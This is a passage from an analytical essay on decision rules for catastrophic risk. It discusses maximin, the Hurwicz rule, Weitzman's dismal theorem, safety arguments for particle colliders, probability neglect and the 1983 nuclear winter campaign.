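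Phillips-Robins thinks that Sunstein's last condition never arises for a policymaker. Following the economist Milton Friedman, he argues that people act as if they had probabilities because they have to choose. Someone invited to a restaurant during an epidemic must go or stay home. He also cites the "Dutch book" argument that people whose bets violate the laws of probability can be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

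But we can infer much less than an exact probability from a choice. Someone who declines insurance that breaks even at 1 in 2,500 acts as if a fire is less likely than that, which is consistent with 1 in 3,000 and with 1 in 3 million. A council that puts the great flood's chance between 3% and 10% could refuse both sides of a bet at 5%. Phillips-Robins replies that officials can't avoid a decision the way they can decline a bet, since doing nothing is also a policy. He is right, but the council can decide using a range, as it did with the three hydrologists.

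His example of a new drug is a better objection to maximin. The drug would probably save thousands of lives over ten years, but there is a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a serious long-term problem. In the worst case, it harms millions of people. If five million would be harmed, the expected number harmed is 50, yet maximin rules out the drug. Gardiner could answer that his conditions don't hold here, because experts have given a probability and thousands of lives are not a minor gain. Gardiner's principle would then survive the objection, but it would not apply to most decisions about medicines.

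Phillips-Robins admits that one extreme outcome can also dominate an expected value calculation. If extinction is bad enough, a tiny and speculative chance of preventing it outweighs a programme that would almost certainly save thousands of people. He therefore wants officials to give a plausible argument in words whenever their figures depend on such a chance.

Some philosophers instead give moral reasons for prioritizing the worst case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Caney's argument that rich people would receive most of the benefits of risking catastrophic climate change, while poor people would bear most of the harm. It interprets him as treating a plausible violation of human rights as if it were certain, as long as another option carries no such danger. This gives a reason to refuse to gamble with other people's lives even when the expected value is good. But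 that condition is hard to meet, and an official choosing between two policies that both endanger people would have to compare the dangers.

### Weighing the best case too

Farber wants regulators to consider the best plausible outcome as well as the worst. In *Uncertainty* (2012) he calls his proposal the α-precautionary principle. Officials would decide what the best and worst cases worth considering are, and how pessimistic to be in balancing them. If the worst case does harm *H*<sub>W</sub> and the best does *H*<sub>B</sub>, the cost of doing nothing is

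α*H*<sub>W</sub> + (1 − α)*H*<sub>B</sub>.

The Hurwicz rule ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes, with the weights set by a number α. Its attraction is that politicians and the public can understand it and argue openly about α, whereas they may not notice a value judgement inside a technical model.

The best case matters a lot for a new technology. Farber's example is nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles. It might lead to new cancer treatments and cheap clean water, but some of the particles damage the lungs of mice. Someone applying maximin would consider only the danger. Farber would allow research to continue, have the health risks studied, and, until more is known, restrict uses that might expose the public to the particles.

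For climate change, he takes the worst case to be the collapse of the world economy, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, and the best case to be a benefit of $1 trillion. Even an optimist who sets α at only 0.01 gets

0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1 ≈ 9,

or a loss of about $9 trillion, which would justify a lot of spending. Farber made a slip here. He based the worst case on an estimate of $10¹⁶, which is $10,000 trillion, and with that figure the answer is $99 trillion. The rule's answer is almost proportional to the size of the worst case, so a tenfold mistake there changes the result about elevenfold.

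There is also an ambiguity about what "worst" means. Farber introduces the rule with two models, one that expects $1 billion of harm and another that expects $10 billion, and averages those two expected values. In the climate calculation, however, he uses the worst outcome itself. Suppose the most pessimistic credible model gives collapse a 5% chance and predicts no other harm. Its expected harm is $50 trillion on Farber's figure, and the same optimist gets

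0.01 × 50 − 0.99 × 1 = −0.49,

a net benefit from doing nothing. With the corrected figure, there is still a loss of about $4 trillion. Officials who adopt the rule would need to say whether they are weighing forecasts or outcomes.

The weight α also works like a probability. An official who sets it at 0.5 chooses as if the best and worst cases were equally likely and nothing else could happen. Farber presents α as a measure of pessimism, although he quotes the economist Nicholas Stern as saying that it may also reflect a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible. An agency that used the same α for every danger would leave out such hunches.

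### What goes into the table

All these rules start from a list of outcomes, and changing the list can reverse the advice. Suppose an engineer tells the council to add a fourth column, in which the dam bursts and does £1,000 million of damage with or without the barrier. The worst loss is now £1,100 million if the council builds and £1,000 million if it doesn't, so maximin switches to not building, as does the Hurwicz rule for every value of α. Under these two rules, adding a worse disaster has removed the reason to protect the town against smaller ones. Minimax regret's advice does not change, and expected value hardly changes if a burst is very unlikely.

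The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it but would harm animals that drink the water. One group of scientists thinks the treatment will work, another thinks the lake will recover anyway, and a third thinks it will die anyway. Hansson counts the lake's death as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. If the third group is right, treatment leads to −17, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone, which Hansson considers the precautionary choice. Minimax regret favors treatment. If the third group's opinion is too far-fetched to include, the worst result of treatment is only −5, and maximin also favors treatment.

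The option that minimax regret selects can depend on which other options are listed. Suppose a councillor proposes moving everyone out of the flood zone for £380 million, which would prevent all the damage. The regret for not building the barrier in a great flood then rises from £50 million to £120 million, because the council could have limited its loss to £380 million by moving everyone. The largest regrets are now £100 million for building the barrier, £120 million for not building it and £380 million for moving everyone. The rule therefore selects the barrier, which it rejected before, even though the new proposal ranks last.

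Expected value is least affected by adding a very unlikely outcome, unless the loss is enormous. But leaving an outcome out treats its probability as zero, which may be a much bigger mistake than giving it the wrong small probability. Farber recommends a method from the research organisation RAND in which analysts test each plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. This makes a decision depend less on one person's choice of worst case. The analysts still choose which assumptions to vary and how far, so the council would learn about a burst dam only if they had included that possibility in the model.

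## Heavy tails and the chance that the analysis is wrong

Expected value already weights extreme outcomes by their probability, but two arguments suggest that analysts often give them too little weight. The first concerns heavy-tailed quantities, for which probability falls only slowly as values become more extreme. The second concerns the chance that a reassuring calculation contains a mistake.

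### Thin and heavy tails

Nobody is twice as tall as the average adult, but an earthquake can be many times larger than any in a country's records. The March 2011 earthquake in Japan was six times larger than the largest previously measured there. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, if earthquakes varied as people's heights do, this one would have been equivalent to a woman 20 feet tall.

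Human heights roughly follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. It has a thin tail, which means that extreme values become unlikely very quickly. Earthquake sizes have a heavy tail, which economists often call a fat tail.

A heavy tail can also come from ignorance. Suppose a hydrologist knows that a measurement follows a normal distribution and knows its average, but has only four observations from which to estimate its spread. If she allows for error in that estimate instead of treating it as exact, the standard method replaces the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has a heavy tail.

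| Distance above the average, in units of the estimated spread | Chance of exceeding it if the estimate is exact | Chance of exceeding it if she allows for error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 50 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 270 |
| 10 | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 3,600 |

Conte and Kelly (2021) give the first of these chances as 0.13%. The heavy-tailed chance is about 13 times smaller at 10 units than at 5, while the thin-tailed chance is more than 10¹⁶ times smaller. The extra probability in the heavy tail comes entirely from the chance that the true spread is larger than the hydrologist thinks.

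### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman applied this reasoning to global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He started with climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. From a rough average of 22 studies cited in the IPCC's 2007 report, he estimated a 5% chance that sensitivity exceeds 7°C and a 1% chance that it exceeds 10°C.

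He then allowed for warming that releases more carbon from permafrost and other natural stores. Climate sensitivity is

1.2°C / (1 − *g*),

where *g* measures how strongly the climate amplifies an initial warming of 1.2°C. A sensitivity of 10°C corresponds to a *g* of 0.88. Weitzman took the released carbon to add 0.067, which raises *g* to 0.947 and the sensitivity to about 22.6°C. When *g* is close to 1, a small error in it makes an enormous difference.

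Weitzman rounded his results to a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates". They look high today. In Hausfather's 2026 runs, warming in 2100 had only a 5% chance of exceeding 6.2°C even under the old highest emissions scenario, although Weitzman was looking a century further ahead.

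In his numerical examples, Weitzman valued the damage by assuming that the welfare people get from consuming an amount *C* is a constant minus 1/*C*. If consumption starts at 1, a fall to a tenth reduces welfare by 9 units, a fall to a hundredth by 99, and a fall to a thousandth by 999. The loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

In the model, each extra degree of warming removes a fixed share of the remaining consumption. Nobody knows the spread of possible outcomes, so the probability distribution for warming has a heavy tail. Suppose each unit in the table stands for a tenfold fall in consumption. Going from 10 units to 20 makes the outcome about 15 times less likely but 10 billion times worse. Rarer outcomes therefore add more and more to the expected loss, making it infinite. With a thin tail, the probabilities eventually shrink faster than the losses grow, so the expected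 loss is finite.

Weitzman named this result the dismal theorem. Strictly, it concerns how much people would give up now for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption, but the expected loss behaves much the same way. Collecting more data doesn't remove the problem, because any finite number of observations leaves some doubt about the spread.

He did not conclude that people should pay an infinite amount. He set a floor on consumption, below which civilisation ends, and based it on a number λ, which expresses the value of avoiding that end as a multiple of consumption. With the welfare formula above, people who face a probability *q* of the end of civilisation would give up this share of their consumption to remove it:

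*q*λ / (1 + *q*λ).

For a probability of 0.5% and a λ of 1,000, the share is 5/6, or 83%, as Weitzman reports. If λ is 100, roughly the figure that studies suggest for one person's own life, the share is 33%, and if λ is 10,000, it is 98%. In practice, then, the theorem's answer can depend mostly on the value of λ, which nobody knows.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's reply

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, thought that the theorem held only under very special conditions. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) concludes that these conditions are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations.

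Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines an asteroid that humanity could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's welfare formula without the floor, people should pay this amount even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller. However, real societies tolerate tiny risks that would be ruinously expensive to remove. If near-zero consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

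A heavy tail also makes the expected loss infinite only if it is heavy enough relative to people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus measured how the frequency of economic collapses falls with their depth, using data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. On his figures, the expected loss would be infinite only if risk aversion was about 4 or more, whereas Weitzman's examples use 2. But these countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it, so the data are a weak guide to a global collapse.

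Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity is no higher than about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this kind of objection, writing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage extreme warming would do.

Nordhaus's best objection is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, they make no difference to a choice between policies, however bad they are. The share of the loss that a precaution removes matters here, as it did in the break-even formula.

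Nordhaus also tested what it would take to cause a catastrophe in DICE, his model of the climate and the economy. Ron Bailey describes the tests in his book *The End of Doom*, quoted in *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology*. Nordhaus defined a catastrophe as a fall in world consumption per person to half its current level or less. It happened only when climate sensitivity was 10°C, damage rose rapidly past a tipping point at 3°C, and nobody acted to prevent it. Even with the other settings at their extremes, people had 80 years to eliminate emissions.

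The tests show that the model doesn't produce catastrophes easily, but this may not be true of the world. According to Weitzman, most such models share a damage formula that economists chose because it was familiar. If 2.5°C of warming costs 2% of consumption under this formula, 10°C costs only about 25%. A model with this formula will seldom produce a catastrophe unless someone adds a tipping point, as Nordhaus did.

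In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by changing the welfare formula or cutting off the tail, but the finite answer then depends heavily on how they do it. He also doubted that people would have time to change course, because about 35% of the carbon dioxide added to the air is still there after 100 years and about 20% after 1,000. But he conceded that he couldn't say how much more governments should spend on cutting emissions.

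Nordhaus is right that the infinite result rests on assumptions about near-zero consumption that no data can confirm, but he doesn't deny Weitzman's valid point that a finite tail can still be too important to ignore. He distinguishes cases in which the estimate never converges as the analyst includes rarer outcomes from cases in which it converges but rare outcomes strongly affect it. Climate change may well be the second kind. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, notes that the IPCC uses "extremely unlikely" for chances of up to 5%, a range that includes most of the dangers people insure against. He attributes about half or more of the expected loss of welfare from climate change to such outcomes.

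### When the argument for safety may be flawed

Nordhaus tested a model with extreme numbers but left most of it unchanged. A model can also be wrong in ways that its settings can't represent.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is the chance of catastrophe only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so

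P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Therefore

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X|A). Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Then

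P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million. This is a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed is the hardest part to estimate, and the estimate of total risk depends heavily on it. In an example, Ord and colleagues set this chance at one in a thousand and get a total risk of about one in a million. If the chance were one in a million instead, the total would be two in a billion.

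Flawed arguments are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all biomedical journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. A flaw can lie in the calculation, the model or the theory behind it. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the Earth, Lord Kelvin calculated that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. Choosing conservative values would not have revealed any of these mistakes.

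### How safe a collider has to be

Around 2000, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new particle accelerator at Brookhaven, New York, would create strangelets. These are hypothetical clumps of matter that might turn the whole Earth into the same kind of matter. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen. Two groups added evidence from cosmic rays, which have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years. One group relied on the survival of the Moon and the other on how rarely stars explode. The second group's main result was that the chance of a catastrophe during RHIC's planned ten years was below 2 in 100 million.

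The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that this is an upper bound and not an estimate. The true risk could be zero. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the true risk were that high. With six billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths would be

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

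Kent thinks that RHIC would never have received permission if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

The physicists had misread their own bounds. The group that studied exploding stars wrote that running RHIC for 500 million years would be safe, but its bound allowed for one expected catastrophe in that time. The group that studied the Moon said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this remark, the group withdrew it and relied on the theoretical arguments.

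For comparison, Kent cites British rules for nuclear waste, which in effect limit the risk of killing about five people to one in a million a year. For an accident that would kill everyone, the same expected number of deaths implies a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. If the loss includes 10¹⁷ future people, the limit becomes about 10⁻²². Kent accepts that the benefits of research might justify a looser limit, but says the physicists hadn't made that case.

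To reassure people by itself, a conservative bound must be low enough to accept as the true risk. The chance that the argument for it is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if so, must be just as low. The second condition is very hard to meet for a bound like 10⁻¹⁵. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument from exploding stars. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

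The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. They corrected for this and still found that the risk was below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound.

When a safety argument fails, people are left with whatever they had reason to believe without it, which may still be that a disaster is unlikely. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider to destroy the Earth, strange matter would have to be stable and come in a negatively charged form. The collider would also have to produce small pieces of it, called strangelets, which would have to survive and keep growing. A flaw in the cosmic-ray argument for the collider's safety doesn't make any of these conditions true. This counts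 against the view of Ord and colleagues, who consider it too bold to put the chance of disaster below 0.15% if the safety report for the Large Hadron Collider is flawed, unless someone gives a reason.

Additional arguments for safety also help, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. A 2008 study of the LHC made three arguments. First, any black holes the collider made would evaporate at once. Second, even stable ones would be dangerous only if they also lost their electric charge quickly. Third, if they did lose it quickly, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. However, Kent warns that bounds based on observations also rely on theory, so the same mistake could undermine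 more than one argument.

### When doubt lowers the estimate

The formula is a weighted average of the report's figure and the figure people would believe if the report were flawed. The result is higher than the report's figure only when the report's figure is the lower of the two.

Suppose a study finds a 95% chance that a certain war would cause a worldwide famine. If there is a 20% chance that the study is flawed, and the chance of famine would then be 30%, the combined figure is

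0.95 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.82.

Allowing for error has lowered the estimate from 95% to 82%. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that doubt can lower an estimate as well as raise it, and say that it raises the estimate in their cases only because they chose cases with extremely low estimates. Someone who cites possible errors against a reassuring study should therefore do the same with an alarming one, especially if it uses deliberately severe values.

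Neither this argument nor Weitzman's justifies assuming the worst. In the one-in-a-billion report, allowing for error raises the chance of catastrophe to one in ten million. Treating the catastrophe as certain would multiply that chance by ten million. Weitzman writes that the most catastrophic extremes are unlikely ever to happen. Both arguments also depend on probabilities, which maximin ignores.

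Taking the infinite loss literally wouldn't help either, because every policy that left a heavy tail would look equally bad, as in Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle. Some remedies may also add heavy tails, as Weitzman says of geoengineering that would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

A one-in-ten-million chance of killing eight billion people means 800 expected deaths, which is a good reason to spend money on safety. If the loss also includes Kent's 10¹⁷ future people, the expected deaths rise to 10 billion, more than the number of people now alive. Even a chance of 1 in 10¹⁵ would mean 100 expected deaths, so eliminating it would outweigh a programme certain to save 50 people. Phillips-Robins conceded this problem with expected value.

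Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil. They answer that nobody knows of any way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more likely to do so than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils, but not when someone has a slight reason to think one option is riskier. With 10¹⁷ lives at stake, a difference of 1 in 10¹⁵ between the two risks outweighs 50 certain deaths.

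The same kind of speculation can favour the risky option. Kent notes that collider research might lead to a discovery that benefits a huge number of future people, and that the chance of this isn't necessarily small compared with 10⁻¹⁵. No experiment could show which of these chances is larger, so the decision would depend on whose guess the official believed.

Guesses of this kind can also be mistaken for calculations. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that he would have stopped if the chance had been more than three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent found no such estimate in the physicists' analysis, which gave good reasons to think this was impossible. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested that Compton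 had made the number up.

Analysts can at least check whether a decision depends on such numbers. Nordhaus uses the example of a rule about how close to a geological fault people may build. An analyst works out the best distance using only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer ones included. If the distance stays near 100 metres, the rarest earthquakes don't matter much, however uncertain their probabilities are. If it goes from 100 metres to 200, 400 and 1,000, officials need to know that the answer depends on where the analyst stops.

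They can also ask for a second analysis. Suppose an independent team reaches the same conclusion as the one-in-a-billion report by another method, also with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw. The chance that both arguments are flawed is then one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still 1 in 10,000, the total falls from one in ten million to about 1.1 in a billion, close to the original report's figure.

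## How worst-case scenarios persuade

Most people who hear about a possible catastrophe get a description without the calculation behind it. That description can change what they believe and what they ask of their government, whether or not its author intended it to. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) compares two imaginary campaigns against drunk driving. One gives the chance of a fatal crash when driving after drinking as 1 in 1,000,000. The other shows a car wrapped around a tree and a grieving family, without a number. Zeckhauser and Sunstein predict that the second would work better. It would also accurately show what such crashes do, and its makers would be trying to save lives. A scenario can therefore be very persuasive even if its author has done nothing wrong.

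### Detailed disasters

Adding a detail to a story can make it more convincing, but never more probable. A flood caused by an earthquake is one kind of flood, so it can't be more likely than a flood from any cause. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, call this the conjunction rule and show that people often break it. One group of students gave an average estimate of 2.2% for the chance that a massive flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. Another group gave an average of 3.1% for the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. One group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations, while another gave a 0.47% chance of both a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland.

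Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Readers of a disaster scenario usually also see only one story, with nothing to compare it to. If the engineer in the flooded town adds a dark night and a drunken gatekeeper to her account of the spillway's failure, the councillors may find it more believable, even though the details make it less likely.

The experiment doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong, though. People who thought about floods in general may have forgotten about earthquakes and so given too low a figure. A detailed scenario can usefully remind people of a danger they had overlooked, as long as they also raise their estimate for the broader event.

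### Fear and probability

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answer was $7 when the chance was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. When the threat was a $20 penalty instead, the medians were $1 and $18. Raising the chance from 1% to 99% increased the median payment 18-fold for the penalty but by less than half for the shock.

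In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) gives that name to this tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and not on how likely it is. He tested for it by asking 83 law students in Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was cancer, while others read that the cancer was gruesome and very painful. Zeckhauser and Sunstein later asked 67 Harvard law students the same questions. The table shows the average payments.

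| Students and description | Risk of 1 in 1,000,000 | Risk of 1 in 100,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, plain | $71 | $194 | 2.7 times |
| Chicago, vivid | $133 | $241 | 1.8 times |
| Harvard, plain | $59 | $241 | 4.1 times |
| Harvard, vivid | $212 | $250 | 1.2 times |

In Chicago and at Harvard, the vivid description made students less sensitive to the tenfold difference in risk. The effect was not statistically significant in Chicago. Zeckhauser and Sunstein report a significant effect at Harvard, but no group there had more than 20 students.

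They also asked 70 Harvard students how much they would want to be paid to accept a shock. The median for a shock that day was $50, whether the shock was certain or had a 1% chance. This doesn't show that fear was responsible, because they included no unemotional comparison, such as a cash penalty. People often ignore differences between small probabilities even when nothing frightens them. In one study that Sunstein describes, people would pay about the same to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000.

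Attempts to confirm the role of emotion have had mixed results. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated another experiment from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, in which people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. In the original, with 40 people, 70% preferred the kiss when they had only a 1% chance of getting what they chose, and 35% when they were certain to get it. In the repeat, with 7,218 people, the figures were 47% and 51%, a small difference in the opposite direction. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the paper's experiments, including the better-known one on electric shocks.

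In *A shocking experiment* (Berns, Capra and colleagues, 2007), 37 people received real shocks and repeatedly chose between options such as a 1-in-6 chance of a strong shock and a 1-in-3 chance of a weaker one. They gave small probabilities too much weight, but no more than people in earlier studies who faced losing money. The team's fitted formula would treat a 1% chance as if it were about 4%, and a 99% chance as if it were about 94%. If payments followed those weights, people would pay about 23 times as much to avoid the 99% chance as the 1% chance. That is close to the 18-fold increase Rottenstreich and Hsee found for the cash penalty, and far from their result for the shock. However, the experiment tested no chance below 1 in 6, and fear might matter more when the chance is tiny.

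Makani et al. (2024) list several later laboratory studies in which people made worse decisions about outcomes that aroused strong feelings. Efendic (2021) confirmed a related finding, that people who learn that something is risky tend to judge it less beneficial. There is good evidence that people respond too little to differences between small probabilities, but the evidence that fear makes this much worse is weaker than Sunstein's essay suggests.

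Neglecting probability can also make people ignore a danger. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, roughly two a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to about 1%.

News coverage affects which dangers people notice. Yudkowsky (2008) describes a study in which people judged that accidents killed as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. Researchers then counted the deaths that two newspapers reported and found that people's errors closely matched the papers' choice of stories. The match doesn't prove that the newspapers caused the errors, since editors may share their readers' interests.

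### Belief in nuclear extinction

Many people in the early 1980s believed that a nuclear war would kill everyone. In *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982), Brian Martin, an Australian researcher who supported the peace movement, argued that this belief had little scientific basis. He estimated that a major war would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, and that famine and disease might kill several hundred million more.

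Martin traced part of the belief to the idea of "overkill", that the world's weapons could kill everybody several times over. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the power of 13,000 tonnes of explosive and killed perhaps 130,000 people, or 10 people per tonne. At that rate, a 6,500-megaton war would kill 65 billion people, more than 12 times the world's population at the time. But a bomb 1,000 times as powerful could not have killed 1,000 times as many people in Hiroshima, because the city had only about 250,000. Martin compared the calculation to saying that the oceans hold enough water to drown everyone 12 times.

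Martin also suggested reasons why people exaggerate without meaning to deceive. Campaigners whose warnings have no effect may make the next one more alarming. Others may confuse the size of a threat with how strongly they oppose it. If a general says that a war would kill 100 million people and still wants more weapons, someone who detests the general's policy may feel that the true figure must be 500 million. Some people may find it convenient to believe in extinction, because it leaves nothing to prepare for and so excuses them from doing anything. Martin did not test these explanations.

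In *Comment on Brian Martin's "Extinction politics"* (Pittock, 1984), the climate scientist Barrie Pittock objected that phrases such as "doomsday beliefs" lumped together different positions held by thoughtful people. Martin replied that evidence for extinction would not settle the political argument, because people drew different conclusions from it according to their values.

### The 1983 campaign

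Nuclear winter reached the public before it reached the scientific journals. In *Nuclear Winter*, a critical 1985 article in Reason, the physician Howard Maccabee reports that the organisers of a conference on the subject hired a public relations agency in April 1983. According to the agency's chairman, the campaign cost $100,000. Sagan's article appeared on 30 October in *Parade*, a newspaper supplement with a circulation of 30 million. The conference opened in Washington the next day and included a television link to scientists in Moscow. The TTAPS paper came out in *Science* on 23 December, together with a paper on the biological effects by the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others.

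At the conference, Ehrlich said there was "simply no question" that the long-term effects of a nuclear war of any size would be catastrophic, and that there was no need to wait for more research. A year later, Sagan treated a National Research Council report as an endorsement of the TTAPS conclusions. Jonathan Katz, a physicist on the panel that wrote the report, corrected him in a letter to the *New York Times*, pointing out that it had stressed "very large uncertainties".

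In a 1988 study of how both sides had argued, Martin noted that the two *Science* papers put their most severe results where readers would see them. The TTAPS paper said in its text that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but its tables and summary highlighted temperatures in the middle of continents. Ehrlich's paper raised human extinction in its summary and conclusion without discussing it in between. It also left out ways of reducing the death toll, such as eating grain instead of feeding it to livestock.

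Both sides claimed to speak for science and accused their opponents of being political. The conference's organisers excluded nuclear strategy because they thought it would distract from the "central scientific message". When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a country that struck first would be committing suicide, Sagan said that this was a policy question. When pressed, he answered that "Nation A" would have committed suicide by attacking "Nation B". Martin thinks that separating science from policy protected the scientists, who had less authority on nuclear strategy than on smoke.

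Russell Seitz called the TTAPS study "worst-case analysis run amok" and accused its authors of passing off conjecture as fact for political reasons. The TTAPS team defended its work and attacked his credentials. Turco described Seitz as a stock investment consultant, although Seitz had a Harvard appointment at the time and had published peer-reviewed research. Martin chose not to judge which side had the physics right. He added that nuclear winter, if it happened, would be just as real whatever its political uses.

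### Four ways to protect a worst case

Saying that an outcome "cannot be ruled out" shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a town resident says that nobody can rule out the dam's collapse this winter, and the engineer has to agree. The statement is as true of a sound dam as of a cracked one, so it gives no reason to worry about this one. But the engineer now seems to have made a concession, and she can't prove that a collapse is impossible. She would do better to describe the last inspection and ask what evidence the resident has. According to Martin, much of the nuclear winter dispute came from a similar disagreement about the burden of proof. Supporters thought they had to show that the worst could happen, while critics expected them to show that it very probably would.

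A headline can leave out the condition a result depends on. The TTAPS team modelled a 100-megaton war in which 1,000 warheads all exploded over cities. Martin says people easily misread the result as showing that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. If armies aimed the same weapons at military targets, few cities would burn and there would probably be little cooling.

People can also make a forecast and then, when challenged, defend it as only a possibility. The editor who printed that the flood was coming may tell an angry hotel owner that the newspaper merely reported what might happen. Reporting a possibility is reasonable, but the headline was a forecast, and the editor can repeat it the following week. Ehrlich could have defended his statements in the same way. At the conference he said that after a full-scale war the "odds are" that the Northern Hemisphere would be finished.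 His paper used a severe case in which the smoke had "adverse but not implausible" properties, which is much easier to defend.

Finally, people may use prudence as an excuse not to correct an estimate. Suppose the hydrologist finds an error and lowers her figure for the great flood from 900 cubic metres per second to 750. A councillor wants to keep 900 to be safe. The council may have good reasons to build for 900, but it should record an estimate of 750 and a safety margin of 150. Otherwise the next engineer will take 900 as the estimate and add another margin.

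### How critics claim too much

People who attack worst cases make similar mistakes in the other direction. Maccabee argued that the 1815 eruption of Tambora tended to refute nuclear winter, because it put about 200 million tonnes of particles into the stratosphere, roughly as much as in the TTAPS team's main case, and cooled the Northern Hemisphere by only 0.4 to 0.7°C. But an eruption of dust is a poor test of what soot would do, because soot absorbs sunlight while ordinary dust mostly scatters it, as Maccabee himself had explained earlier in the article.

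Maccabee's article in Reason also combined favourable assumptions, much as cautious regulators combine conservative ones. If a war made a tenth of the smoke, he wrote, and rain and other processes cut the cloud's opacity to a third, people would hardly notice the effect on climate. He had some evidence for each condition, but the estimate depended on both. By the end of the article he was calling nuclear winter "highly improbable", partly because he expected armies to avoid cities, but he gave no probability.

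Disproving an extreme claim doesn't show that everyone is safe, as Martin's own work illustrates. In 1982 he argued persuasively against extinction, but he also listed Africa and the Indian subcontinent among the regions that would be "relatively unscathed" unless somebody attacked them. In a 1988 study, he reported that an international assessment had since concluded that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it, mainly from starvation. He had warned in 1982, however, that scientists would probably discover further hazards. In climate research, too, RCP8.5's emissions are implausible, but that doesn't rule out severe warming.

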